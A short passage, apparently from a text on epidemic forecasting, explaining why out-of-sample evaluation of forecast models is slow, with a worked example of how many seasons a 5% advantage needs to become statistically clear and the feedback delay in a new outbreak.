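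The main drawback of testing models on unseen data is the time it takes. A season of 30 weekly forecasts for 52 places gives 1,560 forecasts at each horizon, but only one winter wave. Suppose a model is truly 5% better than the ensemble, and that its advantage varies from season to season with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After $n$ seasons, the average advantage has a standard error of $10/\sqrt n$ points, so a 5% advantage takes 16 seasons to reach twice its standard error. By then the modellers will have changed the model many times, and the virus and the reporting system will probably have changed too.

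In a new epidemic, waiting for even one forecast result takes too long. In the 12-week outbreak, a forecaster who submits the first three-week forecast in week 4 does not learn how accurate it was until week 7, a week after the peak. Anyone choosing a model before then must rely partly on how it performed in earlier outbreaks, and consider whether those outbreaks included a turn from growth to decline.
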